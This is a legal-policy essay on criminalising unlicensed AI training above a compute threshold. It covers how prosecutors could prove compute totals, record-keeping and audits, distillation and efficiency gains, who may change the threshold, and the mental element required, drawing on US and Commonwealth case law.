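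Jurors may draw an inference for themselves if the evidence makes it reasonable. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the Court let a jury infer that everyone in a car possessed the handguns found inside, because on the facts of that case this was more likely than not. Missing logs alone are weak evidence of a large total, because a disorganised company that trained a small model might also have none. But suppose cloud bills showed that a developer had used 200 million H100-hours to train one model. The total would exceed 10^26 operations even at 20 percent utilisation, and jurors could properly convict without the logs.

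A legislature could also change the element, making it a crime to use more than 80 million chip-hours of a listed type on one model without a licence. The developer would have a defence if it proved that it used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a developer whose chips ran slowly would have good reason to keep records. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), when it upheld a law requiring a murder defendant to prove extreme emotional disturbance, but it warned that there are limits to how far a state can go in turning elements into defences.

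### Records, audits and a higher line

A duty to keep compute records would solve more of these problems than any change to the rules of evidence. The law could require developers to keep training logs, scheduler logs and periodic copies of the parameters for several years. They could also file a hash of each log with an agency every week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The agency would not learn what the log contained, but it could detect whether Northmoor had rewritten the log later. Northmoor could still falsify entries as it made them.

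Like a reporting duty, the duty to keep records must begin well below the threshold for the main offence, perhaps at 10^25 operations. Otherwise prosecutors would have to prove the missing total to prove that the developer should have recorded it. The penalty also matters, because a dishonest developer would rather pay a small fine for failing to keep records than risk ten years in prison for training above the threshold.

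A certified audit could spare the jury much of the technical detail. An independent auditor would examine the records soon after training, while the engineers still remembered what each job was, and sign a certificate stating the total and its margin of error. The certificate would be very useful to a regulator, but in a criminal trial the auditor would probably have to testify under *Melendez-Diaz* if the audit's main purpose was to produce evidence for prosecutions. A statute can make this testimony necessary less often by requiring defendants to ask in advance if they want to question the auditor, and many would not ask.

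A judge would also have to look beyond the auditor's credentials. In *People of Michigan v. Michael James Carroll* (2024), the trial judge admitted a blood result of 0.26 largely because the laboratory was accredited. The Michigan Court of Appeals found no suggestion that accreditation was enough by itself and sent the case back for a fuller explanation. Compute auditors are in a weaker position because their field has little experience. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed scale of AI audits whose highest level includes surprise inspections and monitoring for deliberate deception. The scale's designers do not think that level is feasible yet.

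The remaining option is to set the criminal threshold above the regulatory one. For example, developers might have to register and keep records from 10^26 operations, but commit a crime only if they trained without a licence above 2 × 10^26. A company that slightly miscounted near the regulatory threshold would not risk prison, and a developer whose model approached the criminal threshold should already have months of records. But moving the threshold does not improve the measurement. A developer with an estimated total of 2.1 × 10^26 could raise the same doubts that Northmoor raises at 1.05 × 10^26.

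The British charging margin works differently because it leaves the legal limit unchanged. If the offence begins at 10^26 and prosecutors charge only when the estimate exceeds 1.43 × 10^26, the true total is still above the limit even if it is 30 percent lower than the estimate. If the legislature moves the offence itself to 1.43 × 10^26, the prosecution needs an estimate above 2.04 × 10^26 to allow for the same error. But a charging margin is only a policy, and a new administration could drop it. A legislature that wanted it to last could require the prosecution to file an expert estimate before charging anyone, and allow the case to proceed only if the bottom of the estimate's range was above 10^26.

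## Distillation, efficiency gains and models below the line

A prosecutor with perfect training records still could not prove the offence against a developer who built a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers can get more capability from each counted operation by training on an existing model's outputs, enlarging a model they already have, or using better methods and data. They can also have the finished model do more computing each time someone uses it, which does not add to its training total. A legislature that puts the threshold in the offence must decide whether to count any of this, who may change the threshold as methods improve, and whether to punish developers who deliberately stay below it.

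### Borrowing from earlier models and computing more in use

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, often one trained by another company. The student's training-compute total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

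That figure is rough, partly because it draws on examples of students a tenth of their teachers' size, and a smaller model may be less capable. In one experiment they chart, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates had other purposes.

Expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version. Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving at 20 to 76 percent. Counting the smaller model's training would not necessarily remove this saving. In one example, the smaller model used 1 percent of the total compute, and the enlarged model needed about half as much compute as one trained from scratch.

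A developer can also rely on computation after training, for example by having a model reason at length or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* says that this may cut the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24. The paper finds that neither the European threshold nor President Biden's revoked order covers such use.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Pistillo and Villalobos's remedy for a 10^26 threshold |
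|---|---|---|
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about 10 times | Cover the student if its teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold to 10^25 |
| Expansion | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| More computation in use | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the extra computation into training operations and add them |

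These proposals are for regulation and would work badly in a criminal statute. If any distillation lowered the threshold to 10^25, a company that did a 2 × 10^25 run with a few thousand examples written by a teacher model would be guilty, even though the examples had saved almost no compute.

Converting use into training is harder still. The conversion rate depends on the task, and even Pistillo and Villalobos make an arithmetic error in their illustration, treating a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per request as a thousandfold increase when it is ten-thousandfold. The extra computation also happens after training ends, and someone else may do it. Suppose Northmoor, the imaginary company from earlier, trains a model with 10^24 operations and publishes the parameters, and a stranger then runs it with a thousand times the usual computation. Neither has done any more training, so an offence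 of training above a threshold does not cover the extra computation.

A legislature worried about this would need separate rules for running models. *Beyond Training* examined 20 possible mechanisms for overseeing how models are used and found that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. It rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### How fast the required compute is falling

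Better methods and data reduce the compute needed without using an earlier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines an efficiency gain as the factor by which an innovation reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations to reach takes 5 × 10^25.

Patel and Han (2026) report the newest measurement in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold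 a year.

Patel and Han's largest models used only 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the American threshold. Some methods improve efficiency much more in large models than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. The twofold rate could therefore be too low for leading models.

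Other estimates are higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI finding that the required training compute halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold. It also cites a threefold estimate, but this is based on prices for running models and does not measure training compute.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster rate by tracking the least training compute any model had used to reach each of several scores. The result depends on the author's subjective weights for those scores. It also includes savings from distillation, which matter for the law but are not improvements in method. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60× per year was too high and 3× too low.

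| Yearly fall | Basis | Compute in one year for a capability that needs 10^26 today | In two years | Time until a developer could match today's 5 × 10^26 model with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, small models | 5.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | Close to Epoch AI's eight-month halving | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 18 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 5 months |

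If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 operations will fall ninefold in two years, to about 1.1 × 10^25. A developer that stayed just under 10^26 operations at that point could build a model about as capable as one that would take 9 × 10^26 today. The offence would then permit much more capable models without any change to its threshold.

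Progress may have sped up in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first large training run. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in that record for the research group METR, found that loss on a logarithmic scale fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

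METR's trend compares loss with release dates, not with training compute, so it cannot separate better methods from larger training runs and does not show that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then did so while applying two years of accumulated research. To the extent that this is right, the newer models improved because they were trained with more operations, which a compute threshold would count.

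Loss would be a poor substitute for compute in a criminal offence. Pachocki proposes it as a shared measure for safety standards, and it does reflect better methods. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens, which makes them hard to compare or regulate. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own private code. A court would need a standard test that everyone could use, and even then nobody could measure the final loss until training ended.

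### Comparing models above and below 10^26

Some models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations already rival some trained with more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released six months after xAI's Grok-3, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. That is at most a twentieth of the compute used for Grok-3, the first model above 10^26. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported about 80 percent for gpt-oss-120B. xAI had reported about 75 percent for Grok-3 without extended reasoning and about 85 percent with reasoning and many attempts at each question. A licensing offence set at 10^26 operations would have covered only Grok-3, though one science test does not establish that the two models are equally dangerous.

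Post-training explains part of the overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's capability index, whose leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, the gap equals about 19 months of progress. American laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but when it was a small share of total training compute, it could add a lot of capability while adding few operations. Pretraining loss does not reflect the gain either, since it does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

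A newer model can outperform a predecessor that used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that GPT-5 was the leading model of its day but used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A criminal threshold set between the two totals would have made only the weaker model illegal. But Epoch AI expected later models in the series to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and its *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

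The most capable models will therefore probably stay above 10^26, while developers below the threshold catch up with older models. A licensing offence would give officials a period in which only licensed developers could lawfully build models with a new dangerous ability. If a model needed 5 × 10^26 operations to acquire that ability, the period could last from five months to two and a half years at the rates in the table above. After that, an unlicensed developer could build an equally capable model without committing the offence.

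### New York's distillation clause

New York legislators addressed distillation in the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025. That text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), gave two definitions of a frontier model. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The second covered any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

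At $3.50 an hour, $5 million buys about 1.4 million hours on an Nvidia H100. That is enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations if the chip uses 8-bit numbers and runs at half its peak speed. The clause therefore covered student models trained with as little as about a twentieth of the compute in the main threshold. The law did not cover student models below $5 million, which spared hobbyists and most academic projects.

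If New York had turned this definition into a crime, the prosecution would have had to prove the teacher's two figures and the student's cost. It would also have had to prove that the developer used "supervised learning", that the student was smaller than the teacher, and that the student had "similar or equivalent capabilities". The defence could dispute each of these. The clause might not cover a student trained by reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its answers, or a student as large as its teacher. Experts could disagree about whether the two models' capabilities were equivalent.

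The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, because the teacher had to meet the main definition itself. A student of a student was not a frontier model, however capable it was. The Act's duties applied only to a "large developer" that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a company whose only such project was a $6 million distillation would have had no duties. In practice the clause mainly covered companies already training very large models.

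The March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the whole article, and the New York State Legislature's new definition has no distillation clause or cost figure. It counts compute from the original training run and from later changes to "a preceding foundation model". That phrase does not naturally describe a new model whose only link to an earlier one is training on its outputs. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same definition, but its emergency orders would cover some distilled models.

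### Whether to count the teacher's compute

Suppose Northmoor uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a student model on a trillion tokens written by a rival's model, the teacher. The teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and uses 4 × 10^11 parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter per token, writing the text took 8 × 10^23 operations. Northmoor's total is 8 × 10^24 if only the student's training counts, 8.8 × 10^24 if writing the text also counts, and 3.1 × 10^26 if the teacher's training counts too.

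Counting the teacher's training makes sense if the student has acquired most of the teacher's abilities. It makes much less sense if Northmoor used the rival's model only to translate recipes, because the student's total would still be three times the threshold even though it may have learned nothing dangerous.

Northmoor may also be unable to find out the teacher's total training compute, because AI companies sell access to models without disclosing it. The transparency report that New York now requires for each new frontier model must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A careful customer could take such a report as a sign that the model is above 10^26, though companies publish similar documents for smaller models. Anyone who trains on text from the internet will also pick up some AI-written text whose source they cannot identify.

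An agency could publish a list of models whose outputs developers may not use for large training projects without a licence. The offence could apply only to outputs deliberately obtained from a listed model in more than a stated quantity. Developers could check the list before they started. If the statute made the model's presence on the list the element of the offence, the prosecution would not have to prove at trial how much compute was used to train that model.

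On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. American companies would hold useful evidence in such a case, including their own training totals and the accounts used to collect the outputs. But Reuters reported in November that distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. Courts also presume that American statutes do not apply abroad, so a statute creating a compute offence would have to expressly cover training in China.

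### Who may move the number

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials raise its training-compute threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous. Section 3(f) would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

The rule that officials may raise the threshold but not lower it fits poorly with the criteria in the same section. The Under Secretary must set the threshold at the level that best covers models presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2028 could help someone build a biological weapon, the criteria would support a lower threshold, but only Congress could lower it. An AI policy group that otherwise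 welcomed the bill wants to reverse the rule, so that officials could lower the threshold but not raise it.

A legislature could reasonably let officials raise, but not lower, a compute threshold that defines a crime, because lowering it exposes new people to prison without a vote in Congress, while raising it frees some developers from that threat. The Constitution probably does not require this limit, since the Supreme Court in *Touby* let the Attorney General add drugs to the controlled list. A legislature could instead let officials move the threshold both ways but require a public hearing and a long delay before any decrease.

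Legislators could also write scheduled decreases into the statute, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. Developers would then know the future thresholds. But no one knows the right rate, and dividing by three each year would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 in a little over four years. By then the law would cover far more developers, and some could finish an illegal run within days.

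An offence could instead count "effective compute", which multiplies the actual operations by the efficiency gain. The threshold would automatically account for better methods. But the jury would have to decide how efficient the developer's methods were, and published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ by a factor of about 30.

### Why a lower threshold cannot apply to past training

The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish acts retroactively. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Chase gave as the main example a law that criminalizes an act that was innocent when it was committed. If Northmoor lawfully trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2027 and Congress lowers the threshold to 10^25 in 2028, prosecutors cannot charge it for the 2027 run.

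Congress could not avoid the ban on retroactive criminal laws by having an agency lower the threshold. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not sentence a defendant under harsher guidelines that the Sentencing Commission had issued after his crime, even though the guidelines were only advisory. A regulation that lowered a criminal threshold would affect defendants much more directly.

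Judges also may not apply an unforeseeable new reading of a criminal statute to past conduct. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students had refused to leave a drugstore's restaurant area. The state law prohibited entering land after being warned not to, but South Carolina's highest court upheld their trespass convictions by extending it to people who stayed after being told to leave. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading. If a court decided that a distilled model's total included the compute used to train its teacher model, a developer that had relied on the ordinary meaning of "training compute" could make the same objection.

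A new threshold can apply to whatever a developer does after it takes effect. If Northmoor is halfway through a run at that point, the operations it performs afterwards are new conduct, so the legislature needs a rule for unfinished runs. The FRONTIER Act would apply a change only to obligations arising after a notice period of at least 180 days. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so that delay would let most developers finish or stop, but it would also give them time to rush through runs that were about to become illegal.

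Raising the threshold does not necessarily excuse earlier crimes. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let prosecutors charge sellers with breaking a wartime price limit that officials had revoked before the indictment. If Northmoor illegally trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and officials then raised the threshold to 5 × 10^26, Northmoor could probably still be convicted unless the new rule provided otherwise.

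### Splitting deposits and staying below the threshold

The leading case on splitting cash transactions to avoid a report began when Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno. He came back with $100,000 cash, and the casino told him it would have to report a cash payment over $10,000. It then provided a limousine and an employee to take him from bank to bank, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each.

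In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished "willful" violations, so the majority held that the government had to prove he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. The justices observed that people can have innocent reasons for keeping transactions small. Congress changed the law within the year. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report, but they no longer have to prove that he knew this was a crime.

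A legislature could copy the amended law and make it an offence to train a model below 10^26 operations for the purpose of avoiding the licence requirement. However, Ratzlaf's payments still totalled far more than $10,000, and splitting them only hid this from the government. A developer that finds a better method really does perform fewer operations, and it has an obvious reason to do so because computing is expensive.

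Courts have long accepted that people may deliberately stay just within a legal limit. Justice Holmes wrote in *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916) that someone on the safe side of a legal line is no worse off for having used everything the law permits. But courts also consider whether an arrangement has a real function. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer created a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it within days. The Supreme Court ignored the company because it had no business purpose.

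| What Northmoor does to avoid needing a licence | Guilty under an offence based only on purpose? | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|
| Improves its data and needs 6 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Lawful, because it performed fewer operations |
| Stops a run at 9.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Lawful, for the same reason |
| Trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and has a subsidiary add 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Evasion, because the total is still 1.2 × 10^26 |
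| Secretly trains a 2 × 10^26 model and releases only a small student | Yes | Guilty of training the larger model without a licence |
| Trains a student on a rival's outputs | Yes | Depends on whether the law counts the teacher's compute |

An offence based only on purpose would produce the wrong result in the first two cases. It would also treat identical projects differently. If two companies each stopped at 9.8 × 10^25 operations, one to save money and the other because its lawyers had warned it about the licence, only the second would be guilty. The law would punish that company for staying below the threshold, which is what the threshold was supposed to make developers do, and companies would learn to exclude lawyers from training decisions.

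The offence works better if the prosecution must prove that the developer split up, relabelled or concealed operations that the law would otherwise have counted together, and did so to avoid needing a licence. This would cover a developer that divided a run with a subsidiary, but not one that used better data or stopped training early. The jury could compare the developer's plan with the run it carried out, and ask whether dividing the work served any engineering purpose. An email about the licence would be evidence of why the developer divided the work, but it would not make a smaller training run a crime.

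This test cannot settle the case of distillation. Northmoor may use a rival's outputs both to save money and to keep its compute total low, and it has not hidden any operations of its own. If legislators think such a model needs a licence, they should say so in the definition of a covered model. An anti-avoidance clause would leave a jury to decide whether the teacher model's compute, which the statute had left out, should have counted.

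## Whether the defendant must know the line was crossed

A developer can train a model with more than 10^26 operations while honestly believing that it used fewer. If unlicensed training above that figure is a crime, the developer's guilt depends on the mental element of the offence. Under strict liability, the belief is irrelevant. If the offence requires knowledge that the threshold was crossed, a jury that accepts the belief as honest must acquit, even if the developer was careless.

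### Four kinds of ignorance

Northmoor's second model, from the earlier example, took 1.14 × 10^26 operations: 8.4 × 10^25 for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 for synthetic data. Suppose the offence counts all three. The company's chief executive might never have heard that large training runs need a licence. She might know the law but think that the reinforcement learning used a tenth of the compute it actually did, which would put the total at 0.96 × 10^26. She might have all three figures but never have added them up. Or she might know the total but wrongly think that the statute counts only pretraining.

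| Mental element | Did not know the law existed | Did not know a fact behind the total | Knew the facts but not the total | Misread what the statute counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse |
| None, with a due diligence defence | No excuse | Excuse if she proves reasonable care | Rarely an excuse | Usually no excuse |
| Negligence | No excuse | Excuse unless a reasonable person would have known | Rarely an excuse | Usually no excuse |
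| Recklessness | No excuse | Excuse unless she ignored a risk she knew about | Excuse on the same condition | Usually no excuse |
| Knowledge | No excuse | Excuse | Excuse, if the jury believes her | Usually no excuse |

Misreading the statute is usually no excuse, because it is a mistake about the criminal law itself. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about synthetic drugs, the Supreme Court held that a seller who knows which substance he is selling can be guilty without knowing that the law controls it. By the same reasoning, an executive who knows how many operations each stage used could not defend herself by saying that her lawyers had misread the definition. She would have a better defence if the licensing agency had told her that synthetic data did not count, since federal courts generally do not let the government prosecute people for reasonably following its official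 advice.

### The case for strict liability

The Supreme Court has long accepted a limited form of strict liability for "public welfare" offences, which mostly concern dangerous goods. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), it held that people who sold certain drugs without the required paperwork could be guilty without knowing that the law covered those drugs. *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled medicines. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain was held personally guilty and fined $250 because rats had got into a warehouse. The Court added that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence.

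These cases rest on the assumption that people who handle dangerous goods should expect regulation and find out what it requires. A company that spends about $100 million to train a model has good reason to expect regulation too. It also controls the logs, chips and staff needed to count the operations, and counting costs almost nothing compared with training. Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to work out which of several hundred employees knew the total.

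Even public welfare offences usually require some knowledge. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped acid without describing it properly in the shipping papers. The Supreme Court held that the company could be guilty without knowing about the regulation, but suggested that someone who thought the acid was distilled water would not be. A developer always knows that it is training a model, but training is lawful below the threshold, so this knowledge gives it no reason to suspect that it may be committing a crime.

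Supporters of strict liability also say that it makes people more careful. Canada's Supreme Court rejected this argument in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), saying that there was no evidence for it and that someone already taking every reasonable precaution has nothing more to do. But a developer can do more by stopping at 0.8 × 10^26 operations instead of 0.98 × 10^26. Strict liability would therefore probably prevent some accidental crossings, but only by making developers treat the threshold as lower than the legislature set it.

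### Why the drug-quantity cases may not carry over

Drug law offers the closest American precedent for strict liability as to an amount. Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute a controlled substance, and separate provisions raise the sentence above stated weights. In the drug conspiracy case *United States v. Collazo* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held by six votes to five that the prosecution must prove the weight to the jury but need not prove that the defendants knew it. The court's model jury instruction, *12.2 Determining Amount of Controlled Substance*, now includes this rule.

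The majority relied partly on the wording. "Knowingly" appears in the subsection that defines the crime, while the drug weights are in a separate subsection that mentions no mental element. A neighbouring provision about using poison on federal land repeats "knowingly or intentionally", so Congress evidently knew how to require knowledge when it wanted to. The majority also reasoned that distributing any amount of a controlled substance is not "entirely innocent". Every other federal appeals court that had considered the question agreed.

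The drug weight in *Collazo* determined how severely to punish people who already knew they were breaking the law. Someone who sells 400 grams of a methamphetamine mixture instead of 500 is still dealing drugs illegally. In a simple licensing offence, however, the compute threshold determines whether the developer has done anything wrong, so a developer that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 has committed no crime.

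*Collazo* would better fit an offence with two levels. Suppose unlicensed training above 10^25 operations carries up to one year in prison, and the maximum rises to ten years above 10^26. Even to seek the higher maximum, the prosecution might have to prove only that the developer knew it had passed 10^25. A developer that kept training without a licence would bear the risk that its total was higher than it thought.

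Defence lawyers think *Collazo* is wrong even for drugs. Stengel, Chen and colleagues, in *Luna-Aquino v. United States*, argue that a fact that raises the minimum or maximum sentence is an element under *Apprendi*, and that courts presume a statute's mental element applies to every material element. The five dissenting judges in *Collazo* took much the same view. The majority answered that *Apprendi* settles who must find the drug weight and how strong the proof must be, and has no bearing on what the defendant must have known.

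The rule is different for attempted crimes. Luis Miguel Castro Alavez went to Hawaii to collect a package containing almost five kilograms of a methamphetamine mixture. He told investigators he knew it probably contained drugs, but not what kind or how much. His landlady had given it to the police before he could take it, so prosecutors charged him with attempted possession. In *USA v. Castro Alavez* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld that conviction but set aside the sentence for it, because the higher penalty required proof that he intended to possess at least 500 grams.

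If investigators shut down Northmoor's run at 0.8 × 10^26 operations, prosecutors who charged an attempt would have to prove that the company intended to pass 10^26, even if the completed offence was one of strict liability. A legislature that wants to stop dangerous training before it finishes could avoid the need to prove intent by making it a separate crime to start a run without first filing a forecast.

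### The case for requiring knowledge

American courts normally presume that a crime has a mental element even if the statute mentions none. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had taken old bomb casings from an Air Force practice range, thinking the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction for stealing government property because the trial judge had not let the jury consider that belief.

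The most useful case for a compute offence is *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police found a rifle in Harold Staples's home, of a type that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Someone had filed down a part and fitted pieces from the military version, so the rifle could fire continuously. That made it a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered one carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew about the feature that made the rifle a machine gun, although the statute did not mention knowledge.

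The Court gave the example of a car whose emissions might rise above the legal maximum between inspections without the owner's knowledge. The justices doubted that Congress would want to imprison that owner unless it said so clearly. They also treated the long sentence as a sign that the offence required knowledge, since the early public welfare offences mostly carried fines or short jail terms.

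Later courts had to apply *Staples* to a numerical limit. A shotgun generally needs federal registration if its barrel is shorter than 18 inches. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1432*, several appeals courts extended the knowledge requirement to short-barrelled weapons and silencers, while two others refused to extend it to some weapons the statute covers. Knowledge is easy to prove if the barrel is 10 inches long, because anyone can see that it is short, but much harder to prove at 17.5 inches if the owner never measured it. Similarly, jurors would readily infer that a developer knew it had passed 10^26 operations if its total was 5 × 10^26, but perhaps not if it was 1.05 × 10^26.

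The Supreme Court also required knowledge of a number in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). The prosecution had to prove that a dealer who sold sexual films knew an actress in them was under 18, because her age separated a lawful film from a criminal one. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a foreign student fired guns at a shooting range after his university had dismissed him and he had lost his right to stay in the country. The prosecution had to prove that he knew he was in the country unlawfully, since most people may lawfully own a gun. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Collazo* that courts presume Congress requires a guilty state of mind for each element that separates innocent conduct from wrongful conduct.

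In an offence with a single threshold, the number of operations is that kind of element. Prosecutors could reply that training a model at this scale is unlike inheriting a rifle. About half of American homes had a gun when the Court decided *Staples*, whereas only a few dozen models will probably have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Court accepted that someone who knowingly has hand grenades need not know that they are unregistered, and a judge might think a very large training run is more like a grenade than a rifle.

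If Congress passed a licensing offence with a long prison sentence and no stated mental element, courts would probably still require proof that the defendant knew the total training compute. Companies have trained large models lawfully for years, and *Staples* treats a history of lawful conduct and a severe penalty as reasons to require knowledge. The result would be less certain if the only penalty were a fine. Congress could settle the matter by expressly making liability strict, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged it could for machine guns.

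In *People v. Ryan* (1993), a man had arranged to receive about two pounds of hallucinogenic mushrooms, and his offence required more than a stated weight of the pure drug. New York's highest court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew the mushrooms contained that much. He knew roughly what he was getting but had no obvious way of knowing the weight of the pure drug. An executive who knows how many chips the company used, but not how many operations they performed, is in a similar position. In 1995 the state legislature changed the law so that prosecutors normally do not have to prove that the defendant knew the weight.

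By analogy with *Freed*, prosecutors might have to prove that Northmoor knew its compute total but not that it knew it had no valid licence. That would be harsh on a company whose licence had expired because of a clerical error. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court required proof that doctors knew their prescriptions were unauthorised, which suggests that a statute using "knowingly" might protect such a company.

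### What "wilfully" adds

In federal criminal law, acting "knowingly" requires knowledge of the relevant facts, and acting "wilfully" generally also requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. Sillasse Bryan filed the serial numbers off guns and sold them without a dealer's licence. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement. The Court has required knowledge of the specific law in a few technical fields, including tax and, in *Ratzlaf*, the splitting of cash transactions.

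An executive who knew her company's total training compute but had never heard of the licensing law would be guilty of "knowingly" training above the threshold, but probably not of doing so "wilfully". Prosecutors would seldom have trouble proving wilfulness against a large AI company, because its lawyers follow new legislation closely. The requirement would do more to protect a small laboratory that fine-tuned someone else's model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the crime is wilfully violating an emergency order, so the developer would learn from the order itself what was unlawful.

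### How other legal systems treat the amount

Hong Kong's building law offers a compromise between strict liability and full knowledge. It was an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, for a contractor to deviate "in any material way" from approved plans. In *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1984), a contractor had removed part of a structure that supported the sides of a building site. The Privy Council in London, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, held that the prosecution had to prove the contractor knew it was deviating from the plans, but not that it knew the deviation was material. The judges thought strict liability on whether a deviation was material would make builders more vigilant.

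A court that followed *Gammon* might require proof that Northmoor knew it was training a model, but not that it knew the total compute used. The comparison is imperfect, because a builder who knowingly departs from approved plans has a warning that something may be wrong. A developer would have the same warning only if an agency had approved a training plan and the developer knew it was departing from that plan.

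Canada has a middle category, which its courts call "strict liability". The prosecution need not prove a mental element, but the accused can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable care. The Supreme Court of Canada established this category in *Sault Ste. Marie*, where prosecutors had charged a city with water pollution caused by the company it hired to dispose of its rubbish. The court treated the offence as one of strict liability because the statute neither clearly ruled out a defence of reasonable care nor used a word such as "knowingly" or "wilfully", according to the passage quoted in Riverview Legal's *Classification of Offences (POA)*.

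Canadian law uses the term "absolute liability" for offences that allow no defence of reasonable mistake. In *R. v. Hickey* (1976), an Ontario appeals court restored a driver's speeding conviction although his speedometer was faulty and he honestly believed he was within the limit. If exceeding a compute threshold were an absolute liability offence, a developer whose monitoring software undercounted operations could not use that error as a defence.

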